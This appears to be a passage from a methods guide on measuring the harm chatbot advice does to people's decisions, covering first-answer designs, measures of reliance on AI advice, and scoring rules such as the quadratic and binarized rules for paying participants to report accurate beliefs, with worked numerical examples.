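Asking people to answer before they see the advice can influence their final answer. If they stay too close to their first answer, a tendency called anchoring, they will resist good and bad advice alike, and the experiment will understate both corrections and harm. But people who have already worked on a problem may also be better at judging the advice.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, found a large effect of the second kind. They gave 130 people two brain teasers that tend to provoke a quick wrong answer. People who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right, while those invited to answer alone before consulting it got 66.7% right. The second group also used twice as many of the ready-made questions to ChatGPT (52 against 26), although the groups were almost the same size. ChatGPT's replies were always accurate,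 so the experiment can't show whether answering first also protects people from bad advice. The researchers excluded 17 people, mainly for inconsistent accounts of whether they had used ChatGPT. Such exclusions weaken the random assignment because they fall on the groups that had access to ChatGPT.

Other evidence is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of AI help with medical images, summarises earlier experiments in which giving a provisional answer before seeing the advice brought marginal gains or made no detectable difference. It also found, as one earlier experiment had, that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. If that holds for chatbots, a design that records people's first answers will make advice look safer than it is for users who ask the chatbot before forming their own answer.

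The best precaution is to treat the first question as part of the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann asked it of everyone, including the people who got no chat, so it cannot explain differences between their groups. They also asked only for a direction, such as sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount" to another player, which commits people less than a precise figure. In 29 of the 30 tasks, this unpaid answer still clearly predicted what people without a chatbot later did. Maier and colleagues asked for a first pledge only from people about to receive advice, so their comparison with the no-advice group mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of having named a figure. A researcher with enough participants can also skip the first question for a random part of each group, to measure directly how much the question affects decisions.

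### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

Knowing that advice misled 10 people does not explain why it did. Research on AI-assisted decisions usually sorts people by whether they followed the advice and whether it was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the standard terms. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Suppose the question in the running example has two possible answers and the chatbot recommends one of them to each person. For 45 people, the recommendation differs from their first answer, and 30 of them switch.

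| | Chatbot right (30 people) | Chatbot wrong (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to its answer | 20 corrected | 10 led astray (over-reliance) |
| Kept their own answer | 10 missed a correction (under-reliance) | 5 stood firm correctly |

The table leaves out the other 55 people because the chatbot agreed with them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such cases don't show whether a person relied on the chatbot, since someone who keeps her answer may be following the advice or her own judgement. This is a serious gap for research on sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with its users.

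Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the standard terms for other reasons. Under those terms, following advice that turned out wrong counts as a mistake, even though it may have been sensible at the time, and a mistake in a close call counts the same as a blatant one. Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often people take the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, here 30 times in 45. They then compare people's earnings with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks the better recommendation in each case.

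Suppose the chatbot showed a calculation in 30 of the 45 disagreements and was right in 27 of them. In the other 15 it gave only an answer and was right in 3. The ideal decision-maker would switch to the chatbot's answer when it showed a calculation and otherwise keep their own. Including the 45 people who were right when the chatbot agreed with them, this would give 45 + 27 + 12 = 84 right answers. Always following the chatbot would give 75, and always ignoring it 60.

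The participants got 70 right answers, 14 fewer than the ideal, which lost them 28p a head. They switched 30 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but sometimes in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the resulting loss discrimination loss. If the participants had instead switched in all 45 disagreements, they would have had 75 right answers. The shortfall of 9, or 18p a head, would be reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely.

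Guo and colleagues separate reliance loss from discrimination loss by calculating the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did. Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal score and this score, and discrimination loss is the gap between this score and what the participants actually scored. To compare experiments with different prizes, they divide both losses by the difference between the ideal score and the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is higher.

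The distinction changed how earlier experiments were interpreted. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Urging them to be more sceptical would hardly help, but showing them when the AI tends to fail might. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from considering people's opinions as well. People therefore had almost no chance of beating the AI, with or without good explanations.

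Later work suggests that people often fail to use much of the information an AI offers. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much of the useful information in a task each party's answers contain. In one task, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of it and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only 30%, so they did better than they would have alone but far worse than if they had copied the AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also uses the AI alone as a benchmark, comparing it with people alone and people with AI in a randomised trial of a risk score for pretrial decisions.

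The ideal user in these models cannot lose by receiving information because she can always ignore it, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds that her decisions can still get worse when looking things up takes effort. After receiving decent advice, even a perfectly rational person may decide that further research isn't worth the effort, and then make worse decisions than if she had received no advice and done the research. She is still better off overall once the saved effort is counted. Researchers who record only earnings would count this as harm, so they should also record how long participants searched and what they read.

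The framework for reliance works only when there is a right answer and researchers know what the person answered before the advice. It also treats advice as a single recommendation to take or leave, while a chatbot conversation may raise several considerations without recommending anything. When every conversation is different, researchers never see the same information twice, so they can only estimate the ideal score. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate.

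### What to report

A study that claims harm should give the average harm in money, its margin of error and the comparison group. Giving the largest possible payoff loss also helps, since losing 20p out of a possible £2 is more serious than losing 20p out of a possible £50.

The study should also report the share of people harmed, as a range if the design does not allow a single estimate. Kallus argues that a change with no average effect is not harmless if it leaves many people worse off. Where possible, researchers should also report who is harmed. Bhargava and colleagues found that low-income employees were significantly more likely to choose dominated plans, which a firm-wide average would not show.

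Finally, the study should describe the worst losses. One chatbot might cost each of 100 people 20p, and another might cost two people £10 each and the rest nothing. The average harm is the same, but losses concentrated on a few people can be ruinous when the stakes are their savings. A standard measure is the average loss among the worst-affected tenth or fifth of participants. In the £2 example, the worst-affected tenth lost £2 each and the worst-affected fifth lost £1 on average. With a single fixed prize, these figures follow from the average harm and the share harmed. They add information when people choose how much to risk, as in an investment task, because the advice can then turn a small mistake into a large one.

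## Paying for accurate beliefs with scoring rules

Advice can do harm by changing what people believe, whatever they decide. If a chatbot convinces the participant that the venture will probably succeed, she may invest, borrow money or talk a friend into joining her. A researcher who observes only the investment will miss the other effects. Instead, the researcher can ask her how likely success is and pay her according to her answer and the result, using a formula called a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if reporting her true belief gives her the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one.

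### The quadratic rule

The most common choice is the quadratic scoring rule, which is based on a method Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. The participant reports the probability q of an event. Her score is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, and she receives that fraction of a prize.

Suppose her true belief is p. Her expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

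Only the last term depends on her report. It is zero when q equals p, and any other report loses her (q − p)² of the prize, so she does best by reporting p. The middle term, p(1 − p), is what even an honest forecaster loses by not knowing what will happen.

Participants don't need to follow the algebra. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* presents a scoring rule as a menu of bets, in which choosing a probability means choosing a pair of payments. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) gave participants a printed table of 149 such pairs. The table below shows a few of these pairs for a prize of £5, with the average payment from each when the true chance is 0.6.

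| Reported probability | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £3.75 | £3.75 | £3.75 |
| 0.6 | £4.20 | £3.20 | £3.80 |
| 0.7 | £4.55 | £2.55 | £3.75 |
| 0.9 | £4.95 | £0.95 | £3.35 |
| 1.0 | £5.00 | £0.00 | £3.00 |

### The cost of an agreeable chat

Suppose a participant correctly believes that an event has a 0.6 chance of happening. She tells a chatbot that she expects it to happen, the chatbot enthusiastically agrees, and her belief rises to 0.9. She reports her belief honestly both times. Her average payment falls from £3.80 to £3.35, a loss of 45p, or (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 of the £5 prize.

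The researcher uses the squared error both to check that honesty pays and to measure harm. In the check, p is the participant's own belief. In the measure of harm, p is the true chance, and the loss comes from faithfully reporting a false belief. The participant cannot see this loss. With a belief of 0.9, she expects to earn £4.55 on average, 75p more than she expected before the chat, so she would have good reason to tell the researcher that the conversation had helped.

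Advice can also reduce the loss. If someone would have said 0.3 on her own and says 0.5 after the chat, her loss falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and she earns 40p more. Researchers should square each person's error before averaging. Suppose a chatbot agrees with whatever each user suspects, so that half of a group moves from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other half from 0.6 to 0.3. Everyone loses 45p, even though the average belief is still 0.6.

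Small errors cost very little. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 loses only 5p, so participants have little reason to think hard about the last few percentage points. Other rules have this problem too. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) prove that any other proper rule with the same highest and lowest payments has weaker incentives than the quadratic rule around at least one belief.

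### Other payment rules

The logarithmic rule scores a report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and the expected loss from reporting q when the true chance is p is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. It penalizes overconfidence much more severely than the quadratic rule. With a true chance of 0.6, moving from a report of 0.9 to 0.99 raises the quadratic loss from 0.09 to 0.15 and the logarithmic loss from 0.31 to 1.18.

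The logarithmic rule gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who reports certainty and is wrong. Experimenters can't charge a participant an infinite amount, so they have to cap the penalty, and Schlag and colleagues note that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper. This is a problem for research on flattery, because a chatbot that tells people they are right will push some of them to report 100%. The logarithmic rule does have an advantage when there are several possible outcomes, because it is the only smooth proper rule whose score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

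Some scoring rules look fair but are not proper. For a reported probability q, a linear rule pays q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Someone with a belief of 0.6 then expects to earn 0.4 + 0.2q, so her best report is 1. Few people seem to notice this. Healy had participants discuss their reports with a partner, and in preliminary results with the linear rule, only one of more than 30 people mentioned exploiting it, and that person's partner dismissed the idea. But in an older experiment that Healy cites, reports under a linear and a proper rule were similar in early rounds and diverged later. An improper rule is therefore a greater risk in a study with 30 questions than in one with two.

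A simpler method is to pay a fixed prize for an answer close enough to the right one, such as £5 for coming within five percentage points. This takes one sentence to explain, and because there is only one prize, participants should give the answer they think most likely to fall within that range, whatever their attitude to risk. But the right answer must be a number, such as a probability the researcher has calculated or the share of people who cooperated in a game. For a single event that either happens or doesn't, the right answer can only be 0 or 100%, so a participant who thinks the chance is 60% would never win by reporting 60% and should report something close to 100% instead.

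The band rule also gives participants a reason to report something other than their average estimate. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 40% chance that the right answer is exactly 90%, and otherwise that it is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 80%. Her average estimate is 69%, which the quadratic rule would reward her for reporting, but under the band rule she should say 90%. The band rule is also a poor measure of how much harm advice does. If the right answer is 60%, she loses the whole £5 whether a chatbot moves her from 60% to 66% or from 60% to 90%.

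### From scores to decisions

A theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989 connects the squared error in a stated probability to real decisions, and *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains it in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if an event happens, and a computer draws the ticket's price at random between £0 and £10. The true chance of the event is 0.6, so the ticket is worth £6 on average. A participant who believes the chance is 0.6 buys the ticket at any price up to £6. After the agreeable chat, she believes it is 0.9 and buys at any price up to £9.

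The chat changes her decision only when the price falls between £6 and £9. This happens 30% of the time, and she then overpays by £1.50 on average, so her expected loss is 0.3 × £1.50 = 45p. She lost the same amount under the quadratic rule with a £5 prize. Ambuehl and colleagues used the same arithmetic to calculate an expected loss from the gap between two valuations.

The result extends beyond tickets to any decision to act only if the event is likely enough. Levinstein's example is a woman who should carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above two-fifths, given how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying it for nothing. Each such decision has a threshold, θ, above which acting is the better choice. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows how to add up the losses across thresholds. Let the loss be 2θ for acting needlessly and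 2(1 − θ) for failing to act when necessary. Someone with a belief of q acts whenever the threshold is below q. Her total loss over all thresholds is then the penalty in the quadratic rule. If the event doesn't happen, it is the integral of 2θ from 0 to q, which is q². If it happens, it is the integral of 2(1 − θ) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)².

Schervish proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted collection of such decisions, and that every weighting produces a proper rule. The quadratic rule gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic rule weights each threshold by 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much each decision matters. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that two rules can rank the same forecasts differently.

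For example, suppose one chatbot raises people's estimate of a probability from 60%, which is correct, to 90%. Another convinces them that a 10% risk is 0.1%. The first does about nine times as much harm by the quadratic rule (0.09 against 0.01), but the second does more by the logarithmic rule (0.37 against 0.31). If the risk is a house fire and the decision is whether to insure, the logarithmic ranking is more sensible. But Levinstein adds that even the logarithmic rule fits poorly for extreme probabilities, since nobody's decision to insure depends on whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million.

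This measure of harm assumes that people act sensibly on the beliefs they report, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes explicit. If the participant says 0.9 but wouldn't bet on it, the 45p measures a loss she would never suffer. The evidence is fairly encouraging. Healy lists eight experiments that compared people's stated beliefs with their moves in games. In seven, people mostly chose the best response to their stated beliefs. In the other, which used 14 different games, their moves and beliefs were inconsistent. Schlag and colleagues also find tentative signs that stated beliefs predict actions better when researchers pay for accuracy. However, none of these experiments involved a persuasive chatbot.

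### When one decision matters most

A loss averaged over every possible decision can be very different from the loss in the decision a person actually faces. The participant with $10 should put it into the venture that pays $30 only if the chance of success is above one-third, and the true chance is 0.25. Suppose a chatbot raises her belief from 0.25 to 0.35. The quadratic loss is 0.01, or 1% of the prize. But her belief is now above one-third, so she invests and loses $2.50 on average, a quarter of her money.

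Advice can also worsen her beliefs without changing her decision. If the true chance were 0.4 and the chatbot moved her belief from 0.4 to 0.9, the quadratic loss would be 0.25, but she would have invested anyway, so the advice would have cost her nothing.

Doctors have made a similar complaint about using the quadratic score to judge medical predictions. If a biopsy makes sense once a patient's risk of cancer exceeds a threshold somewhere between 5% and 20%, a score that also counts thresholds of 70% or 90% includes decisions no doctor would consider. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose averaging the losses over only the plausible range of thresholds.

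In the ticket example, with prices anywhere from £0 to £10, moving from a correct belief of 0.25 to 0.35 costs the participant 5p on average. If prices are always between £2 and £5, the same mistake costs about 17p, because the price is more likely to fall between £2.50 and £3.50, where the participant now wrongly buys. The drawback is that a narrower price range rewards honest reporting only for beliefs within that range. Someone whose belief is 0.6 and someone whose belief is 0.9 would both buy at every price up to £5, so neither has any reason to report which belief she holds.

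A researcher interested in one particular decision should therefore observe it directly and use the scoring rule to find out whether a change in belief explains it. The scoring rule is the better main measure when the belief could affect many decisions that nobody can predict, as when a user asks a chatbot where house prices are heading.

### The distortion from risk aversion

The argument so far applies to participants who care only about their average payment. Most people are more cautious than that, and under the quadratic rule a risk-averse person should shade her report towards 0.5. Doing so narrows the gap between the two possible payments, and a report of exactly 0.5 pays £3.75 whatever happens.

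Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which says how much a person values each sum of money. A common example is the square root, for which four times the money is only twice as good. Armantier and Treich show that someone with utility u reports the q that satisfies

p(1 − q)u′(S₁) = (1 − p)q u′(S₀),

where S₁ and S₀ are her payments if the event does and doesn't happen, and u′ is the value of a little extra money at each payment. With square-root utility, no other income and a belief of 0.70, the solution is about 0.65. On a £5 prize, she gives up just over a penny on average to narrow the gap between her two payments from £2.00 to about £1.50.

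A distortion of five percentage points matters because it grows as people become more confident, so it also distorts the measured harm of advice. With the same square-root utility, someone whose belief is 0.6 reports about 0.58, and someone whose belief is 0.9 reports about 0.83. A researcher who compares these reports with the true chance of 0.6 finds a loss of about 27p instead of 45p. Random assignment makes the two groups equally cautious on average, but it doesn't solve this problem. People whom the chatbot has made overconfident understate their confidence more, which hides part of the harm.

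Armantier and Treich tested the theory with 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants chose payments for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. As predicted, people overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, with the switch near one-half. Multiplying the payments by ten, so that the largest slightly exceeded a new graduate's monthly salary, increased the bias. When the payments were hypothetical and participants received a flat fee instead, the bias was smaller but the answers were noisier.

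Caution doesn't fully explain these results. The bias was larger for events whose chances were harder to work out, even when the true probability was the same. Under standard theory, that difficulty shouldn't matter. Some people may have reported probabilities nearer the middle simply because they were unsure.

Smaller prizes don't reliably reduce the distortion that risk aversion causes in reported beliefs. With square-root utility, the best report is the same for a prize of £5 or £500, and for some other kinds of risk aversion, smaller prizes make the distortion worse. Researchers can instead measure the distortion and correct for it. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009) extends scoring rules to people who don't simply maximise their average payment. Participants first report on events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, and the researcher uses these answers to infer true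 beliefs from later reports. If someone reports 0.65 when the known chance is 0.70, the researcher corrects a later report of 0.65 to 0.70.

This correction takes many extra questions. Schlag and colleagues report that many people answer 0.5 for a range of middling probabilities, and the correction fails for them because the researcher cannot tell which belief a given 0.5 represents. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, considers such repairs inadequate and would replace the quadratic rule with a menu of simple choices between bets. The best-known alternative keeps the quadratic formula but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Any second paid task that depends on the same event further distorts answers, because participants can use one answer to hedge against losing on the other.

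### Forecasts with delayed answers

Many of the beliefs that chatbots influence are about the future, such as whether a share price will rise by the summer. The researcher can still use a scoring rule by recording the report now and paying after the outcome is known. For participants who care only about the average payment, a delay or some doubt about being paid reduces the value of every possible payment by the same proportion, so they still do best by reporting honestly, though the incentive is weaker. The payment date must be the same whatever happens. If participants received their money as soon as the event occurred, but had to wait until a deadline if it didn't, impatient people would have a reason to distort their reports.

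Long delays cause other problems. Participants may move away or stop answering emails, and Armantier and Treich warn that someone who expects a chance to bet on the event later may distort her report now. The researcher also learns only whether the event happened, not its true chance, and a single result can be very misleading. In the £5 example, people with the false belief of 0.9 earn 75p more than people with the correct belief of 0.6 if the event happens, and £2.25 less if it doesn't. Because the event happens 60% of the time, people who got the bad advice are more likely than not to earn more in an experiment with one such question. Adding participants won't help, because the same event determines everyone's payment.

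The researcher needs many unrelated questions. With 100 questions like this one, the average loss would still be 45p, with a 95% margin of error of about 29p either way. If possible, it is better to ask about events whose chances the researcher can calculate, such as draws from an urn. Payments still depend on the draw, but the researcher can calculate the harm from the known probability. A compromise is to ask about past events that participants cannot identify, such as how an unnamed company's shares performed in an earlier year. The researcher can then pay everyone the same day.

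### Claims that nobody can check

Researchers can never check some claims, such as whether a participant was right in a quarrel. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a way to pay for honest answers to such questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share (a geometric average), and she loses points for inaccurate predictions. If 40% of people say they were right and the average prediction was 30%, each of those people earns ln(40/30), or about 0.29 points, for that answer.

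The method rewards opinions that are more common than people predicted. It works because someone who holds an opinion tends to take this as evidence that others hold it too, so she expects the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. In a large group, and under certain assumptions about how people form opinions, she does best by answering honestly as long as everyone else does. Schlag and colleagues describe a related method from 2005, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. Honesty is an equilibrium there too, but not the only one, so a group could settle on dishonest answers.

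Neither method can measure harm, because both reward sincerity rather than accuracy. If a chatbot convinced everyone in a group of the same falsehood, they could all report it honestly and still be paid. A researcher could use the truth serum to check that people really hold the opinions they express after a chat, and then report how far the chat changed those opinions. To put a monetary value on the change, she would need a related question whose answer can be checked, such as how a panel of strangers would judge the quarrel.

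## Paying in lottery chances to remove risk attitudes

Under the quadratic scoring rule, a cautious participant moves her report towards 50% to narrow the gap between the two sums she might receive. Offering a smaller prize doesn't reliably prevent this. The researcher can instead pay in chances of winning one fixed prize. The participant then gets either the whole prize or nothing, so moving her report towards 50% can't narrow the gap.

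### The binarized scoring rule

Healy traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s. Its best-known form is the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013. The rule quickly became economists' preferred way of paying for beliefs.

Suppose the prize is $8 and the participant reports a probability q that an event will happen. If it happens, her chance of winning the $8 is 1 − (1 − q)². If it doesn't, her chance is 1 − q². These are the quadratic formulas again, but the score is now her chance of winning the prize instead of her share of it. By the same algebra, her overall chance of winning, P, is highest when she reports her true belief.

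Her attitude to risk doesn't affect her best report because only two payments are possible. If she values $8 at u(8) and $0 at u(0), her expected utility is u(0) + P[u(8) − u(0)]. Caution may change the difference u(8) − u(0), but as long as she prefers $8 to nothing, she does best by making P as large as possible. The person with square-root utility who believed 0.70 and reported 0.65 under the quadratic rule should now report 0.70.

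Experimenters can run the rule without showing anyone a formula. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the participant wins if her report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't, she wins if her report is below the larger one. When the event happens, someone who reported 0.8 loses only if both numbers exceed 0.8. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so she wins 96% of the time, as the formula requires.

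### The assumption about two-stage lotteries

The participant faces two layers of chance, first the event and then the draw for the prize. The theory assumes she treats them as a single lottery with the same overall chance of winning, which economists call reducing a compound lottery. If she thinks the event is 80% likely, she must treat a 96% chance of $8 if it happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't as equivalent to an 84% chance of $8.

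Healy says the general evidence for this assumption is mostly negative, although results with scoring rules have been better. Hossain and Okui had the same people use both the binarized rule and the quadratic rule paid in money, and found that people reported more accurately under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same result when different people used each rule.

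A participant who looks at the two chances separately will notice a tempting trade. The table shows her chances of winning when the event is that a computer picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and the true chance of red is 0.8.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
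| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If she reports 0.7 instead of 0.8, she loses 5 percentage points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one. This lowers her overall chance of winning by one point, but she has to weight the two columns by 0.8 and 0.2 to see that.

The more confident a participant is, the more attractive it looks to shift her report towards 50%. If she moves it slightly from her true belief, her gain in the unlikely case is p/(1 − p) times her loss in the likely case, where p is the probability she gives the likely case. The ratio is 1.5 for a belief of 0.6, 4 for 0.8 and 99 for 0.99. Healy and Kagel point out in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that every incentive-compatible scoring rule must have this ratio, so a different formula would not remove the temptation.

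### Matching probabilities and price lists

In another method, the participant compares the event with a known chance. For example, she might choose between $8 if the venture succeeds and a ticket with a known chance of winning $8. Her matching probability is the known chance at which she would be equally happy with either. David Grether proposed the method in 1981, and Edi Karni analysed it formally in 2009.

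To give her a reason to answer honestly, a computer draws a chance at random between 0 and 100%. If the draw is above the number she named, she gets a ticket with that chance of winning. Otherwise she gets the bet on the venture. Suppose her true matching probability is 25%. If she says 40% and the computer draws 30%, she gets the bet, though she would prefer a 30% ticket. If she says 10% and the computer draws 15%, she gets a 15% ticket, though she would prefer the bet. If she says 25%, she always gets whichever of the two she prefers.

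Participants often find this confusing, and Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a list of simple questions. This is a price list:

| Question | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if the venture succeeds | 1% chance of $8 |
| 2 | $8 if the venture succeeds | 2% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 25 | $8 if the venture succeeds | 25% chance of $8 |
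| 26 | $8 if the venture succeeds | 26% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $8 if the venture succeeds | 100% chance of $8 |

Almost everyone prefers Option A at the top and Option B at the bottom, so the participant only has to say where she would switch. The computer fills in the other answers, picks one question at random and gives her the option she chose there. She can't gain by giving a false switch point, because it would only replace some of her preferred options with ones she likes less.

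The price list needs a weaker assumption than the binarized rule. The participant only has to avoid a set of answers that is worse on some questions and better on none, without combining any chances. Healy and Kagel prove that anyone who meets the condition for the binarized rule to work under every rescaling of its payments will also answer the price list honestly, but the reverse doesn't hold.

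Even if she reports her switch point honestly, it may differ from her belief. If she dislikes bets with unknown odds, she might think the venture has a 30% chance of success and still prefer a 25% ticket. A confident chatbot could raise her switch point by making the venture feel less uncertain, even if she thinks success is no more likely than before.

Showing choices in a list can also change people's answers. Healy reports an experiment with Alex Brown in which participants saw a whole list of choices between safer and riskier options. When only row 14 could count for payment, 70% took the riskier option in that row, but when any row could count, 52% did. The difference almost vanished when each row had its own screen, at 56% and 59%. But 33% of people switched back and forth between safer and riskier options on separate screens, compared with 5% on the list, and few participants would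 complete 100 separate screens.

A middle option is to raise the known chance step by step and let the participant say when to stop. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared this "clock" method with asking participants for a number, and Healy and Kagel list the result as favoring the clock.

### Putting a price on the venture

The random draw in these methods comes from a 1964 procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak for measuring how much money something is worth to a person. The rule for selling a ticket at a randomly drawn price is an example. The procedure can also be written as a list of choices: "the ticket or $0.01", "the ticket or $0.02" and so on, up to more than anyone would pay. Because the participant owns neither option, Healy expects the list to avoid the usual gap between what people will pay for an object and what they demand to sell it.

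A price in money and a matching probability measure different things. Suppose a chatbot raises the price a participant puts on the venture ticket from $4 to $6. She may now think success is more likely, or she may mind the risk less. If her matching probability is still 25%, the chatbot probably changed her attitude to risk and not her forecast. A researcher who collects only the price cannot tell which one changed, and the difference matters because only a false forecast is clearly a mistake.

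A price list can also measure a participant's median estimate of a quantity, such as what a £100 investment will be worth in a year. In each row, she chooses between winning the prize if the investment ends at or above that row's value and a 50% chance of winning the prize. She switches at her median, the value she thinks the investment is equally likely to end above or below.

### What people do when they see their chances

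Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory says. The rule failed both of the modest tests they proposed. The first was that telling people about the incentives should make truthful reports more common. The second was that most people who see the bare payoffs should pick the one that the theory says is best.

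For the first test, 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh each played ten rounds. In each round, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red as a number out of ten. Participants reported the probability that the urn was red, so they only had to repeat the number on the screen. Everyone learned from the instructions that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8. The groups differed in what else they learned about their chances.

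| What participants saw | False reports, all odds | False reports, odds other than 50–50 | …moved towards 50% | …moved towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No winning chances | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Chances revealed after each round (rounds 1–2) | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
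| Chances revealed after each round (rounds 9–10) | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| The random draws described in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

The last two columns break down the false reports for odds other than 50–50, except for the few that went past 50% to the other side.

Showing participants the winning chances nearly doubled the rate of false reports. False reports in this group missed the stated odds by 17 percentage points on average. Only 15% of the group gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who weren't shown the chances. Participants' caution in separate questions about gambles had no link to their false reports, so the old explanation of risk aversion doesn't fit. Some participants said they preferred to stay at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

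The calculator let participants enter a belief and see the overall chance of winning for every possible report. It removed the lean towards 50%, but two in five reports on uneven odds were still false. Danz and colleagues compared the groups and estimate that about 38% of the false reports on uneven odds came from the task itself, such as confusion about the question. About 25% came from failing to combine the chances, and the other 37% came from something else about the incentives.

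In the group that learned its chances gradually, false reports rose over the session. Most of the increase was in reports that moved towards the nearer extreme, which rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while reports that moved towards 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. These figures are imprecise because they come from two rounds at each end of the session. They support the finding that learning about the incentives leads to more false reports. Danz and colleagues also treat them as further evidence of a pull to the centre, but the evidence for that comes mainly from comparing the groups that did and didn't see their chances from the start.

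Participants also had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which is closer to what people do with advice. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of those who saw their winning chances reported exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't.

For the second test, 162 people chose directly from the pairs of winning chances, with no mention of beliefs. They knew the red column had a 20% or 30% chance of counting. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance, 51% chose a pair that was more even than the best one, and 20% chose a pair that was more lopsided. Nobody told them which choice was best, so the test may partly reflect difficulty with the arithmetic. But if a payment rule works only when people believe a researcher who tells them which choice is best, the payment itself gives them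 little incentive.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether new participants with a different screen would behave the same way.

### A dispute about the screen

Healy and Kagel recruited new participants at Ohio State University and got very different results. People answered alone and also in pairs, who had to agree on a number by text chat so the researchers could read any plans to misreport. Under the binarized rule, with the chances of winning displayed, 96.6% of individuals correctly gave the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar as 60%, and 84.8% correctly gave the chance of heads as 50%. Pairs rarely discussed reporting something they didn't believe, though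 they did so a little more with the binarized rule than with the price list.

These questions are a weak test of the pull to the centre, because 50% is the centre and 60% is close to it. Danz and colleagues also found far fewer false reports at 50% than at 20% or 80%.

Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the Pittsburgh experiment and concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface. Participants in Pittsburgh moved a slider and saw the winning chances change beside it, but the true odds may have been displayed too small. Online participants typed a number instead. Healy and Kagel also changed several other things, and they ask readers not to say that the original finding failed to replicate.

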